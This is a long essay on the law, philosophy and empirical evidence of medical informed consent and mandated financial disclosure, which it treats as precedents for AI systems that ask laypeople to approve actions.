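# Informed consent and mandated disclosure as precedents for AI systems that ask non-experts for approval

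## What consent and disclosure rules ask of a layperson

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily after being told the material facts. Doctors need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they experiment on people. Finance and consumer law rely more on mandated disclosure, which legally requires the better-informed party to give the other party specified information before a decision. For instance, a company selling new shares to the public must supply a prospectus, and a lender must state what a loan will cost.

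Consent and disclosure rules both address a problem that now also arises when an AI system asks its user for approval. One party knows far more about the decision, but the other must agree before anything can go ahead, and agreeing has consequences, such as allowing a surgeon to operate or a bank to collect payment. The layperson's information also usually comes from the party asking for approval. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, an American appeal ruling that shaped the modern doctrine of informed consent, Judge Robinson (1972) called the patient's dependence on the doctor for information "well-nigh abject".

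It is not obvious that the less informed party should have the last word, and for most of medical history few doctors thought patients should. *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes one of Plato's characters mocking a doctor who explains things to patients: "you are not healing the sick man, but you are educating him".

### The elements of informed consent

Writers usually break informed consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, thought writers might agree more on this list than on anything else in the field.

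Competence, or capacity, means the ability to perform a particular task. A person may be competent to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated, dangerous one, or competent this month but not last month. The ability comes in degrees, but the rules require a cut-off, so everyone above it decides for themselves and someone else decides for everyone below it.

Consent must be voluntary, which rules out coercion, usually defined in philosophy as threatening people with serious harm if they refuse. Whether the lack of a decent alternative also makes consent involuntary is more contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a very sick patient who must choose between an unpleasant drug and death. If that choice made consent involuntary, no doctor could legitimately supply the drug, which seems absurd.

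Comprehension is what a person can show they have understood when tested. Many people who feel informed do badly on these tests.

Doctors have often left out the last element, even though it seems obvious. *Informed Consent* (1995), an encyclopedia article by Beauchamp and Faden, describes a 1982 survey in which Louis Harris and Associates asked American physicians what informed consent meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. In a related question, 9 percent mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Most seem to have thought of informed consent as explaining things to people. The public understood it even less, with 21 percent saying they didn't understand the term at all. One of the public's most popular answers was that patients let the doctor do whatever he sees fit.

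### From the doctor's custom to the patient's question

Consent law at first required only the patient's permission. Mary Schloendorff entered New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. Doctors found a lump and told her they could identify it only by examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination but, by her account, told the house physician, a night nurse and the doctor giving the ether that there must be no operation. A surgeon removed the tumour while she was unconscious. She developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers.

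In a famous sentence from *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), Judge Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote that every adult of sound mind may decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the surgeons, who were not its servants, were solely responsible for the wrong. As the LSU Law Center points out, Cardozo required only "bare bones" consent, meaning permission for the procedure, however little the patient knew about it.

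The requirement to inform people before they consent entered consent rules through research. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners set out ten principles, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The first requires subjects to have legal capacity, freedom from force and deceit, and "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" to make an enlightened decision. Researchers must explain the experiment's purpose, duration, methods and foreseeable hazards. Each researcher is also personally responsible for ascertaining the quality of the consent, a duty they cannot safely delegate. Most of the other principles apply regardless of consent. For example, researchers may not run an experiment that they have reason to expect will kill or disable subjects, except perhaps when the physicians are also subjects. Ethics committees later took over much of the enforcement of such limits.

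Disclosure rules reached ordinary medicine in 1957, with the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo had sued over an aortography, in which doctors inject a contrast medium into the aorta so that it shows on an X-ray. His doctors admitted that they had not explained the details of the procedure or its possible dangers. The court held that a doctor may not withhold facts that a patient needs for an "intelligent consent", or play down known dangers to get that consent. In the same passage, it worried that a full list of remote risks might frighten an anxious patient out of a fairly safe operation, so it allowed the doctor some discretion, "consistent with the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent". The court did not explain how a doctor could exercise that discretion and still disclose fully.

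Most American courts decided what doctors had to tell patients by asking what doctors customarily disclosed. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, the court rejected that standard. William Spence, a surgeon, had proposed a laminectomy, the removal of part of a vertebra, for Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI typist with back pain. When Canterbury's mother called to ask whether the operation was serious, Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. She signed a consent form after the operation. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence testified that about one percent of laminectomies lead to paralysis, and that telling patients this was bad practice because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

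Robinson doubted that any real custom of disclosure existed. Doctors called to describe one might simply give their own opinions, and a general habit of saying nothing might pass for a professional standard. His deeper objection was that if medical custom fixes what doctors must reveal, doctors decide how much of the patient's right to choose survives. He held instead that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that would probably matter to a reasonable person in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position. Doctors may still act without consent in an emergency, and they may withhold information that would itself harm the patient, but they may not withhold information merely because the patient might say no. The court sent Canterbury's case back for a new trial, and the surgeon ultimately won, according to Canterbury's obituary in the Valley News.

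British courts did not make the same change in full until 2015. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, expecting her first child. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and in 9 to 10 percent of their vaginal births the baby's shoulders get stuck in the pelvis. In most cases staff can free the baby without lasting harm. Freeing Montgomery's son took twelve minutes, and lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, had not told her about the risk. McLellan testified that if she routinely mentioned it, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in mothers' interests.

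Montgomery had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the size of the baby. The Scottish courts held that this did not oblige McLellan to tell her the risks, because she had not asked about specific ones. Under that rule, a patient had to know roughly what could go wrong before she was entitled to hear about it. Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister were both general practitioners, so few patients would probably have been better able to ask.

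In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the Supreme Court found for the patient. Giving the main judgment, Lords Kerr and Reed (2015) held that identifying an operation's risks is a matter of medical expertise, but deciding whether to discuss them with the patient is not, because her decision may depend on things unrelated to medicine. The older approach had treated these as one question. The judges adopted the reasonable-patient test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. Whether a risk is material does not depend only on how likely it is, since a small risk can matter a great deal to someone with a good alternative. They also said that a doctor does not meet the duty to inform by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely demanding a signature.

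The judges considered the objections that consultations are short, that lawsuits might increase, and that the outcomes of those lawsuits would be harder to predict. Kerr and Reed replied that professional guidance had long required much the same conversation, and that patients who knowingly accept a risk may be less inclined to sue. They conceded that outcomes would be less predictable but thought the rule justified this. They argued from principle, and nobody in the case offered evidence that patients who are told more understand more.

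### Disclosure by statute

The US Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929, requires a company offering securities to the public to register the offering and provide a prospectus describing its business, finances and management. Federal officials review the disclosure but do not judge whether the shares are a good buy. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to tell consumers the cost of credit before they commit to it. The main figures are the finance charge in dollars and the annual percentage rate, which combines interest and certain fees into one yearly rate so that borrowers can compare loans.

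After *Canterbury*, a surgeon has to consider what someone in the patient's position would want to know. A lender works from a list that officials drew up in advance, and the list is the same for every borrower, whatever their financial experience. Ordinary contract law deals with fraud, duress and incapacity, but neither disclosure statute requires the seller or lender to find out whether the customer has understood anything. The assumption is that people who have the facts can look after themselves.

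### What a consent is for

There is little agreement on why anyone should have to obtain informed consent. *Moving from 'fully' to 'appropriately' informed consent in genomics* (2022), a bioethics paper, reports that there is no canonical account of its justification or goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses seven rationales. Three purposes matter most for a layperson dealing with an expert.

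One purpose of consent rules is to protect the person's welfare. Patients generally know their own interests better than a doctor does and care about them more, so a veto protects them from careless or overconfident professionals. Negligence law relies heavily on this purpose. In *Canterbury*, Judge Robinson held that a doctor's silence about a risk, "however unpardonable", has no legal consequence unless the risk comes about and injures the patient. The patient must also show that a prudent person in the same position would have declined the treatment if told of the risk.

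Another justification for informed consent is self-determination. On this view the choice belongs to the patient even if the doctor would choose better, and a doctor who hides a risk has wronged the patient even if the operation goes perfectly.

Consent also makes an act legitimate and shifts responsibility for it toward the person who gives it. In a phrase the genomics paper quotes, consent can turn "a trespass into a dinner party", and Kerr and Reed wrote of patients "living with the consequences of their choices". The party asking therefore has its own reasons to want a yes. *Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent* (2022) lists protecting researchers and institutions from liability among the functions of consent.

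The purposes of consent can conflict. A competent Jehovah's Witness may agree to an operation on condition that the surgeon gives her no blood. Her consent expresses her own values and makes the operation legitimate on those terms, but it protects her health poorly, since she may bleed to death when a transfusion would have saved her. Whether her consent worked depends on which purpose it was meant to serve, and a rule that improves one result can easily worsen another.

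### Authorization and compliance

Faden and Beauchamp argued that "informed consent" has two meanings, which people constantly confuse. In one, it is an autonomous authorization, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorizes a professional to do something. Someone who merely goes along with a proposal has not authorized it, as when a child submits to a spanking from the school principal. Many patients submit to doctors in much the same way. Someone who authorizes an act lends their own authority to it and takes on some of the responsibility.

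In the other meaning, which they call effective consent, consent is informed if it satisfies the institution's or the law's rules. A person can give either kind of consent without the other. They imagine a nineteen-year-old, Carol, who gives a kidney to her injured twin after years of thinking about it and detailed talks with the transplant team. She has authorized the surgery as fully as anyone could, but the age of consent for surgery in her state is twenty-one, so her consent is not effective, and her parents sue. A real North Carolina statute, as it then stood, allowed the opposite: a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even when the actual patient had not.

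Institutions understandably prefer effective consent, because a court or hospital can check a form far more easily than a state of mind. Faden and Beauchamp accepted that rules must take account of cost and fairness to professionals, but they still thought autonomous authorization was the right standard for judging them. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it yields more genuine authorizations, turns away fewer of them, and lets through fewer consents that are valid only on paper. Applying that test requires evidence about what people understood when they signed.

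### Principals and AI systems

A principal is the person on whose behalf a doctor, adviser or AI system acts, and a non-expert principal knows less about the decision than the doctor, adviser or system does. Intent alignment is the aim that an AI system should try to do what its principal wants, which is a different aim from doing what is good for the principal. McLellan, by her own account, was acting in her patients' interests, and she kept quiet because she knew what they would want. Making an AI system ask before it acts is an obvious safeguard, but a system that knows more than its user about the proposed action also describes that action and chooses which alternatives and risks to mention. A user who presses "approve" has given effective consent under whatever rule required the click, but may not have authorized the action, just as a patient who signs a form may not have authorized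 the treatment.

Better explanations may not close the gap entirely. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that robots built to seem alive trigger social reactions that even well-informed people may be unable to resist. They cite a robot that people helped for nearly 30 percent longer when it followed a script matched to their cultural background. Their argument concerns physical robots, which tend to provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen, so it may apply only partly to a system that asks for approval in text.

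## How much patients and trial participants understand when they consent

Since about 1980, researchers have tested how well people understand what they consent to, mostly in clinical trials. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 of these studies, covering 135 groups of participants or, sometimes, parents of child patients. They left out studies that tried to improve understanding and studies of people with cognitive deficits, so their estimates describe ordinary consent procedures.

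| Part of the consent | Share who understood (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8 | 70.6–80.3 |
| Nature of the study (that it was research) | 74.7 | 68.8–79.8 |
| Voluntary participation | 74.7 | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0 | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6 | 63.5–75.1 |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0 | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2 | 55.3–75.7 |
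| Other treatment available after withdrawing | 64.1 | 53.7–73.4 |
| That the trial compared treatments | 62.9 | 45.5–77.5 |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9 | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3 | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomization | 52.1 | 41.3–62.7 |

Most participants knew they could leave the trial. Only about half understood placebos (dummy treatments) or randomization (assigning treatments by chance). Two thirds showed some understanding of the risks, but little more than half could name one. The intervals are wide partly because the individual studies gave very different results.

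People with less education were less likely to understand randomization, placebos and their right to withdraw. Critically ill patients were less likely to be able to name a risk. In low-income countries, fewer participants understood that they could refuse or leave. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some may not do so because they fear their doctor's disapproval.

Understanding did not improve significantly over the 30 years for any part of the consent. Nguyen and colleagues offer four possible explanations: understanding may have reached a ceiling, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement. A ceiling seems unlikely, at least for randomization. In START, an HIV trial, 81.2 percent of about 4,200 participants correctly answered a question about randomization, according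 to *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (2017).

More recent results vary just as much. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026), 86.4 percent of 884 participants got at least five of seven questions right. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* (2024) reports that only 26.3 percent of participants in a malnutrition survey in a conflict-affected part of Ethiopia knew that the survey was research, and 27 percent knew that they could withdraw. The 2015 estimates still seem to be the broadest available, because a later meta-analysis by Mihiretu, Bekele and colleagues (2024), *Patient knowledge of surgical informed consent and shared decision-making process*, covers only surgical patients in Ethiopia.

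There is less evidence about ordinary medical care than about trials. In *The reality of informed consent* (2021), Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suggest that ordinary patients probably understand no more than trial participants do, because trial staff may explain things more thoroughly. This is a guess, but it fits the results of a study at one cancer center, *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* (2022). In that study, 20 percent of patients could not correctly name their own diagnosis, both in routine care and in trials. Most patients in both groups said they understood well.

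### How many people understand everything

Someone deciding whether to join a trial needs several of these facts at once, and the share of people who understand all of them must be lower than most of the figures in the table. Take freedom to withdraw (75.8 percent), voluntariness (74.7 percent), risks (67.0 percent) and randomization (52.1 percent). If understanding one of these had no bearing on understanding the others, the share who understood all four would be

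0.758 × 0.747 × 0.670 × 0.521 ≈ 0.198,

or about 20 percent. It cannot be higher than 52.1 percent, because everyone who understands all four understands randomization. In practice, people who understand one point are probably more likely to understand the next, which would put the answer somewhere between 20 and 52 percent. The four figures come from different studies of different people, so this is only an illustration.

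A few researchers have measured joint understanding directly. Laura Beskow and colleagues wrote a simplified consent form for a biobank, a store of tissue samples and health data for research, and tested people on it with 21 true/false questions. Participants took the test online and had plenty of time to read. Only 20 percent answered every question correctly, according to *Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting* (2021). This matches the calculation above only by coincidence, since the test covered different facts and many more of them. People who got a question wrong reread the relevant part of the form and tried another question on the same topic. Even then, about a third failed to get full marks, according to Beskow and Weinfurt's *Exploring understanding of “understanding”* (2019).

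### What the tests measure

Some of the variation between studies comes from how they tested understanding. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed 14 studies that used written questionnaires, excluding interviews and studies that only asked people whether they felt informed. The share who understood randomization ranged from 10 percent among rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96 percent in one group considering an HIV vaccine trial in the United States. In Mali, 85 percent of urban participants in a malaria vaccine study understood that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21 percent of rural participants.

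Most questionnaires test recall, but an Italian study of neurology patients let them look up the answers in the consent form. About 97 percent of those who found the right passage understood the study's benefits, compared with about 35 percent of those who did not. Patients may not need to memorize a fact if they can find it when they need it, but many in this study could not find it even with the form in front of them.

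People can also remember the facts and still not see how they apply to them. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, Chan, Silberman and colleagues (2025) tested 175 patients and caregivers at a Toronto children's hospital on a consent form or video for a patient registry. Participants answered about 90 percent of the 11 factual questions correctly. Only about 35 percent correctly answered the one question that required an inference, which was whether they were eligible to join.

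All the questions were true or false, so guessing would get about half of them right. If people who don't know an answer guess, a score of 90 percent means that about 80 percent knew it. A score of 35 percent is worse than guessing, which suggests that many people believed the wrong answer. The registry was for children with one kind of arthritis, which only 20 of the 76 patients had, and perhaps the others assumed that nobody would show them the form unless they qualified. Chan and colleagues suggest that inferential questions may be harder, or that neither the form nor the video explained eligibility well. One question is not enough to settle this, but a patient's decision often depends on this kind of inference, such as realizing that a warning about an operation's danger for people with diabetes applies to her.

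Measured understanding also depends on the type of question. Nguyen and colleagues found that fewer people seemed to understand a study's purpose, its voluntary nature or their freedom to withdraw when researchers used open-ended questions, which people must answer in their own words. Closed questions probably overstate understanding, because people can recognize an answer they could not have produced. Open-ended questions may understate it for people who have trouble expressing themselves.

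Researchers have tested people's understanding at times ranging from before they signed the consent form to more than five years later. The later the test, the fewer people could name a risk or understood the confidentiality rules. A late test partly measures memory, so a low score does not prove that someone signed without understanding. But participants need to remember some facts after they sign, such as their right to withdraw, because they are unlikely to use a right they have forgotten.

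Asking people whether they understood is much easier than testing them, but it is a poor substitute. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) had 275 Romanian adults read a consent text for an imaginary diagnostic procedure. On average, participants scored 6.81 out of 8 on a test of their understanding and rated it themselves at 4.22 out of 5. The correlation between test scores and ratings was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the ratings put people in exactly the same order as the test. A doctor who relied on the ratings would do better than chance but would often be wrong about individual patients.

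People who scored badly were also about as willing to sign as people who scored well. This sample was young, mostly university-educated and not facing a real procedure, so real patients might well do worse. Tănase and colleagues conclude that people often overestimate their understanding, but their averages do not really show this, because the two scales are not comparable. The Argentine study gives better evidence of overconfidence, because 51.4 percent of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high but only 14.3 percent scored high on the test.

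### Whether valid consent requires understanding

Philosophers call consent valid if it makes an act legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual view is that valid consent requires people to fully understand everything the doctor or researcher has disclosed. If that view is right, a large share of trial participants never gave valid consent, and researchers have known this for decades without stopping their trials.

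Beskow and Weinfurt's test of biobank consent covered only the points that a panel of experts had agreed people must understand for their consent to be valid. They then told the panel how many people had failed and asked what should happen to them. On several points, more than 30 percent of the panelists who replied now said that people who didn't understand should still be allowed to join. "We all kinda backed down," one panelist said in a follow-up interview. Some argued that biobanks carry little risk and that other safeguards protect donors. More than three quarters of those interviewed still wanted some minimum level of understanding, though most wanted a low one. The panel may have set its original standard too high, or it may have lowered the standard because it was inconvenient.

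Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, argue that the purpose of disclosure is to stop researchers from controlling people's decisions by withholding information, rather than to ensure understanding, as is usually thought. Suppose an experimental drug has a risk that nobody has discovered. A participant who understands the known risks, and knows there may be others, can validly agree to take it. If the researcher knows about the extra risk and hides it, the participant understands just as much as before, but the consent is no longer valid, so a lack of understanding can't be what invalidates it.

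On their account, a participant must understand only three things: that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what it would permit. Researchers must disclose much more than this, in language they have reason to think participants can follow. They have a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. In an example from the same account, a man stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant. His consent might be valid, but enrolling him would still be wrong.

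Millum and Bromwich infer that few participants in past trials gave invalid consent. That may be too optimistic even under their own theory, because Nguyen and colleagues report that about a quarter of participants did not understand that taking part was voluntary. Someone who doesn't know they can refuse has arguably not understood that anyone is asking for their consent.

*Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2020) also separates what people must hear from what they must understand, but requires more understanding. Dougherty imagines a refugee trapped in a collapsed shelter and a medic who does not speak the refugee's language. The medic could pull the refugee out at once, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would avoid that risk but carry a 10 percent chance that the shelter would collapse first and kill the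 refugee. The medic could also prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. The medic can convey only the first option, by gestures, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

The medic has hidden nothing and has explained as much as possible, but Dougherty argues that the thumbs-up does not justify moving the refugee, who knows nothing of the paralysis or the alternatives. The medic has to do whatever is in the refugee's best interests, as if the refugee were unconscious. A thumbs-down might still matter, since Dougherty thinks people need to understand less to refuse than to consent.

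Dougherty concludes that valid consent requires a grasp of the main risks and benefits and of the alternatives. Consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand other things that a doctor or researcher must disclose, such as minor side effects or, in many cases, who is paying for the study. Someone who has tried and failed to understand a particular side effect can still accept it if they know roughly how likely it is and how bad it would be. On this view, an average comprehension score is a poor measure of whether consent was valid, because it mixes essential facts with inessential ones. The comprehension figures for risks (67.0 percent) and alternative treatment (64.1 percent) matter more, but neither is high enough to be reassuring.

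Some lawyers want courts to require understanding as well as disclosure. Gutmann Koch (2024), in *Reforming Informed Consent to Include Comprehension*, points out that American consent law looks only at what the doctor disclosed, which encourages doctors to protect themselves by telling patients too much. Under the proposed rule, a court would also ask whether the patient understood the risks, benefits and alternatives. The court could instead ask whether the doctor had made sure that the patient understood, but Gutmann Koch thinks courts would too easily confuse that question with the existing one about disclosure.

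Gutmann Koch argues that the rule would help patients who disagree with their doctors. Doctors are more likely to question a patient's competence when the patient rejects their advice. If the doctor has checked that the patient understands, a refusal is more likely to reflect the patient's values than a misunderstanding. Gutmann Koch also hopes the rule would reduce inequalities in care, since patients with less education tend to understand less of what doctors tell them.

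The rule could have the opposite effect. It would make doctors liable for patients' comprehension, which they can neither observe directly nor fully control. Gutmann Koch admits that comprehension is also hard to measure reliably. A cautious doctor might decline to treat patients who do badly on a test, many of whom the rule is supposed to help.

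## Whether financial and contract disclosures inform the people who receive them

Borrowers and shoppers agree to long documents far more often than patients do, usually with nobody there to explain them. A lender or seller can normally satisfy a disclosure law by handing the document over. The document helps customers only if they read it, understand it and apply it to the decision, and at least some of them choose differently as a result. Researchers have measured each of these steps, though rarely more than one or two in the same study.

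### Receiving and reading

A company can deliver a disclosure that almost nobody notices. The best-known attack on disclosure laws, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), cites a survey in which fewer than 1 percent of internet users noticed websites' privacy policies.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) tracked 45,091 American households for a month as they visited the websites of 66 software companies. Each company posted its license agreement online but let people buy or download the software without opening the agreement. Visitors opened the license in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software. Many of these visitors were only browsing, but of the 3,534 who reached the checkout, only six (0.17 percent) opened the license.

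Even the few shoppers who opened the license probably didn't read it. The median time on a license page was 29 seconds, and the average license ran to nearly 2,300 words, which takes eight to ten minutes to read. In the final version of the study, which covered 90 companies, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) still found that only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license.

In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler (2012) compared software sellers that displayed their licenses more and less prominently, and found that prominence made almost no difference to whether people read them. Getting to the license takes one click, so it must be the effort of reading and understanding it that deters people.

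In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read, and 93 percent agreed to them. Almost everyone missed the clauses that let the company pass their data to employers and the National Security Agency and required them to hand over their first-born child. The students had little at stake, and no court would enforce the clause about the child. But a real company, PC Pitstop, got a similar result when its license promised $1,000 to anyone who wrote in. It took four months and 3,000 downloads before someone did.

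Larger stakes and legal training do not seem to make people read disclosures. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, quotes Judge Richard Posner on signing the papers for a home loan: "I didn't read, I just signed".

### Understanding

Borrowers' knowledge of their interest rates improved after the Truth in Lending Act mandated disclosure. In a 1971 study that Bakos and colleagues describe, about 14 percent of families could accurately estimate the rate on their own loans before the Act, and 21 percent could afterward. Knowing the rate on an existing loan does not show that a borrower compared lenders before taking it.

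The annual percentage rate was also harder to interpret than its designers hoped. According to the studies Ben-Shahar and Schneider reviewed, most consumers think it applies to the amount they first borrowed, but it applies to what they still owe. If someone borrows $1,000 for a year at 10 percent and repays it in equal monthly installments, the interest comes to about $55, because the debt shrinks every month. A borrower who makes the usual mistake expects to pay $100 in interest. In one study, as people learned more about the annual rate, they knew less about the finance charge in dollars.

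People misunderstand disclosures partly because the forms are poorly designed. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Federal Trade Commission economists Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested mortgage disclosures on 819 recent mortgage customers. With the standard forms, half the participants could not identify the loan amount, two thirds did not realize that they would owe a penalty if they refinanced within two years, and almost nine in ten could not identify the total up-front charges. A prototype form that Lacko and Pappalardo developed raised the average share of correct answers from 61 to 80 percent.

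This is one of the strongest results in favor of disclosure, because only the forms differed, not the loans. It probably also overstates what people would understand at a real closing. Participants were asked to study the forms, had no salesperson rushing them, and weren't at risk of losing a house. Even so, they got a fifth of the questions wrong with the better form.

American brokers and investment advisers must give ordinary clients a short summary of their services, fees and conflicts of interest, called Form CRS. In 2018, before the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the form, the research organization RAND tested a draft. About nine in ten people surveyed said the form would help them make more informed decisions. In separate interviews, however, people were confused about how the types of account and financial professional differed, which was much of what the form was supposed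 to explain. The survey mainly collected opinions rather than testing understanding, and people may feel informed when they are not, as with medical consent.

### Applying the information and choosing differently

A borrower can understand every number on a form and still not know which loan to take. About a third of Lacko and Pappalardo's participants could not tell which of two loans was cheaper when they used the standard forms. That comparison was relatively easy because it had a right answer, but Bubb points out that the annual percentage rate does not settle most of the choices a home buyer faces. A longer loan may have a higher rate but smaller monthly payments. A loan with a penalty for early repayment may be cheaper for someone who keeps the loan and more expensive for someone who refinances. The right choice depends on the borrower's plans, which no standard form can include.

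Few studies of disclosure track what people go on to decide. The best is probably *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2011), a field experiment with a national chain of payday lenders. Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. A typical fee is $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, an annual rate of about 390 percent, and many borrowers keep renewing. In the experiment, some customers received extra information on the envelope that held their cash. The most effective version added up the fees in dollars, which on a $300 loan came to $45 after two weeks and $270 after three months, many times the cost of using a credit card.

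Over the next four months, customers who got this version borrowed about a tenth less often. The law already required the lenders to state the annual rate, so customers could in principle have worked all this out themselves, but having the arithmetic done for them apparently helped. Most customers kept borrowing, and the experiment can't show how many of them were making a mistake, since some may have had no cheaper way to pay an urgent bill.

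Other disclosures have changed behavior without measurably improving people's knowledge. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6 percent, according to a study Bubb discusses. Customers' knowledge of the calories in their food did not improve significantly. But more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when explaining their choices, so the signs may have worked mostly by reminding them to care about these things.

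Bubb discusses the graphic cigarette labels that American regulators proposed in 2011. In a survey of smokers, 41.5 percent underestimated the chance that smoking would kill them. The other 58.5 percent had it right or overestimated it. Frightening pictures tend to raise everyone's estimate, so they would make most smokers' beliefs less accurate, even if many of them quit. Bubb thinks there may be a good case for such labels, but that regulators should have to justify them as they would a restriction on the product. A change in behavior is not enough to show that disclosure worked if its purpose is to let people decide for themselves.

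### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider believe that failure is inherent in mandated disclosure and that better drafting can't fix it. They criticize laws that make an expert give a standard package of information to a novice who faces an unfamiliar and complicated choice. They don't deny that information helps people, but they think that a mandate succeeds only if lawmakers, disclosers and customers each do several difficult things well, and that this rarely happens.

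One problem is that a single disclosure can contain more than people can process. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. The warnings that American police must give to suspects average 96 words, and a psychologist who studied them estimated that people can probably process fewer than 75. Mortgages and insurance policies are much longer. If lawmakers shorten a form, they may leave out a fact that a particular customer needs, but few people will read a form that includes everything.

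Shorter forms would not solve what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the accumulation problem, because every disclosure competes for attention with all the others. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, their essay in The Regulatory Review, describes a simplified mortgage form that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed after the 2008 financial crisis. The form did well in experiments, but at a real closing borrowers receive it along with about 50 others, often more than a hundred pages in all. No single agency has the power to reduce the total. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare people's attention to a common pasture, because each lawmaker uses a little more of it without counting the disclosures that others require.

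This is a serious objection to the laboratory evidence. If people received Lacko and Pappalardo's prototype as one form among 50, they might score much lower than 80 percent.

Lawmakers still have good reasons to keep adding disclosures. They usually act after a scandal, when doing nothing looks callous. A disclosure rule costs the government very little and bans nothing, so it appeals both to people who want to protect consumers and to people who dislike regulation. The Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act 92 to 0. When a disclosure fails, the obvious remedy is to require a fuller one. Lawmakers face no comparable pressure to remove a disclosure, because nobody can identify a particular customer whom a shorter form would have protected.

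Even honest companies and professionals have trouble complying with disclosure rules. A vague rule leaves them guessing what to include. Ben-Shahar and Schneider list more than twenty possible side effects of aspirin, from heartburn to life-threatening allergic reactions, and ask which ones a doctor should mention. A detailed rule may be no easier to follow. The Federal Reserve's regulations under the Truth in Lending Act became so complicated that, according to one legal scholar, its own pamphlets explaining how to comply violated them. The safest course is often to disclose everything. A dishonest seller has a further reason to do this, because a long document can hide an unwelcome fact while satisfying the law.

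Finally, customers may not want to make the decisions that disclosure laws leave to them. In a 2005 survey, only 42 percent of American workers said that they or their spouse had tried to work out how much they needed to save for retirement. The rest might not want a longer pension booklet.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure mandates do harm, partly because required information crowds out information that people need more. Craswell, otherwise one of their critics, describes an experiment that supports this in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013). Cornelia Pechmann studied an ad in which UPS truthfully said that it charged less than Federal Express for delivery by 10:30 the next morning. Of the people who saw the ad, 37 percent wrongly concluded that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5:00 in the afternoon. When Pechmann added small print saying that the comparison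 covered only 10:30 deliveries, that share fell to 29 percent, but the share who correctly understood that UPS was cheaper for 10:30 deliveries also fell, from 47 to 33 percent.

Mandates may also weaken competition. Collecting data and drafting forms cost a small firm about as much as a large one, so the small firm pays more per customer. New York City seems to have recognized this when it limited its calorie-labeling rule to chains with at least 15 restaurants.

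Disclosure can also do harm by displacing stronger protection. American courts may refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided term as unconscionable, but they usually also require some unfairness in how the seller obtained agreement, such as hiding the term. A seller who has disclosed the term in the prescribed way can argue that nothing was hidden. If the court accepts this, a customer who never read the form is worse off than if the law had not required one. Lawmakers may also feel that they have dealt with a problem once they have passed a disclosure rule. Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser feel freer to give biased advice.

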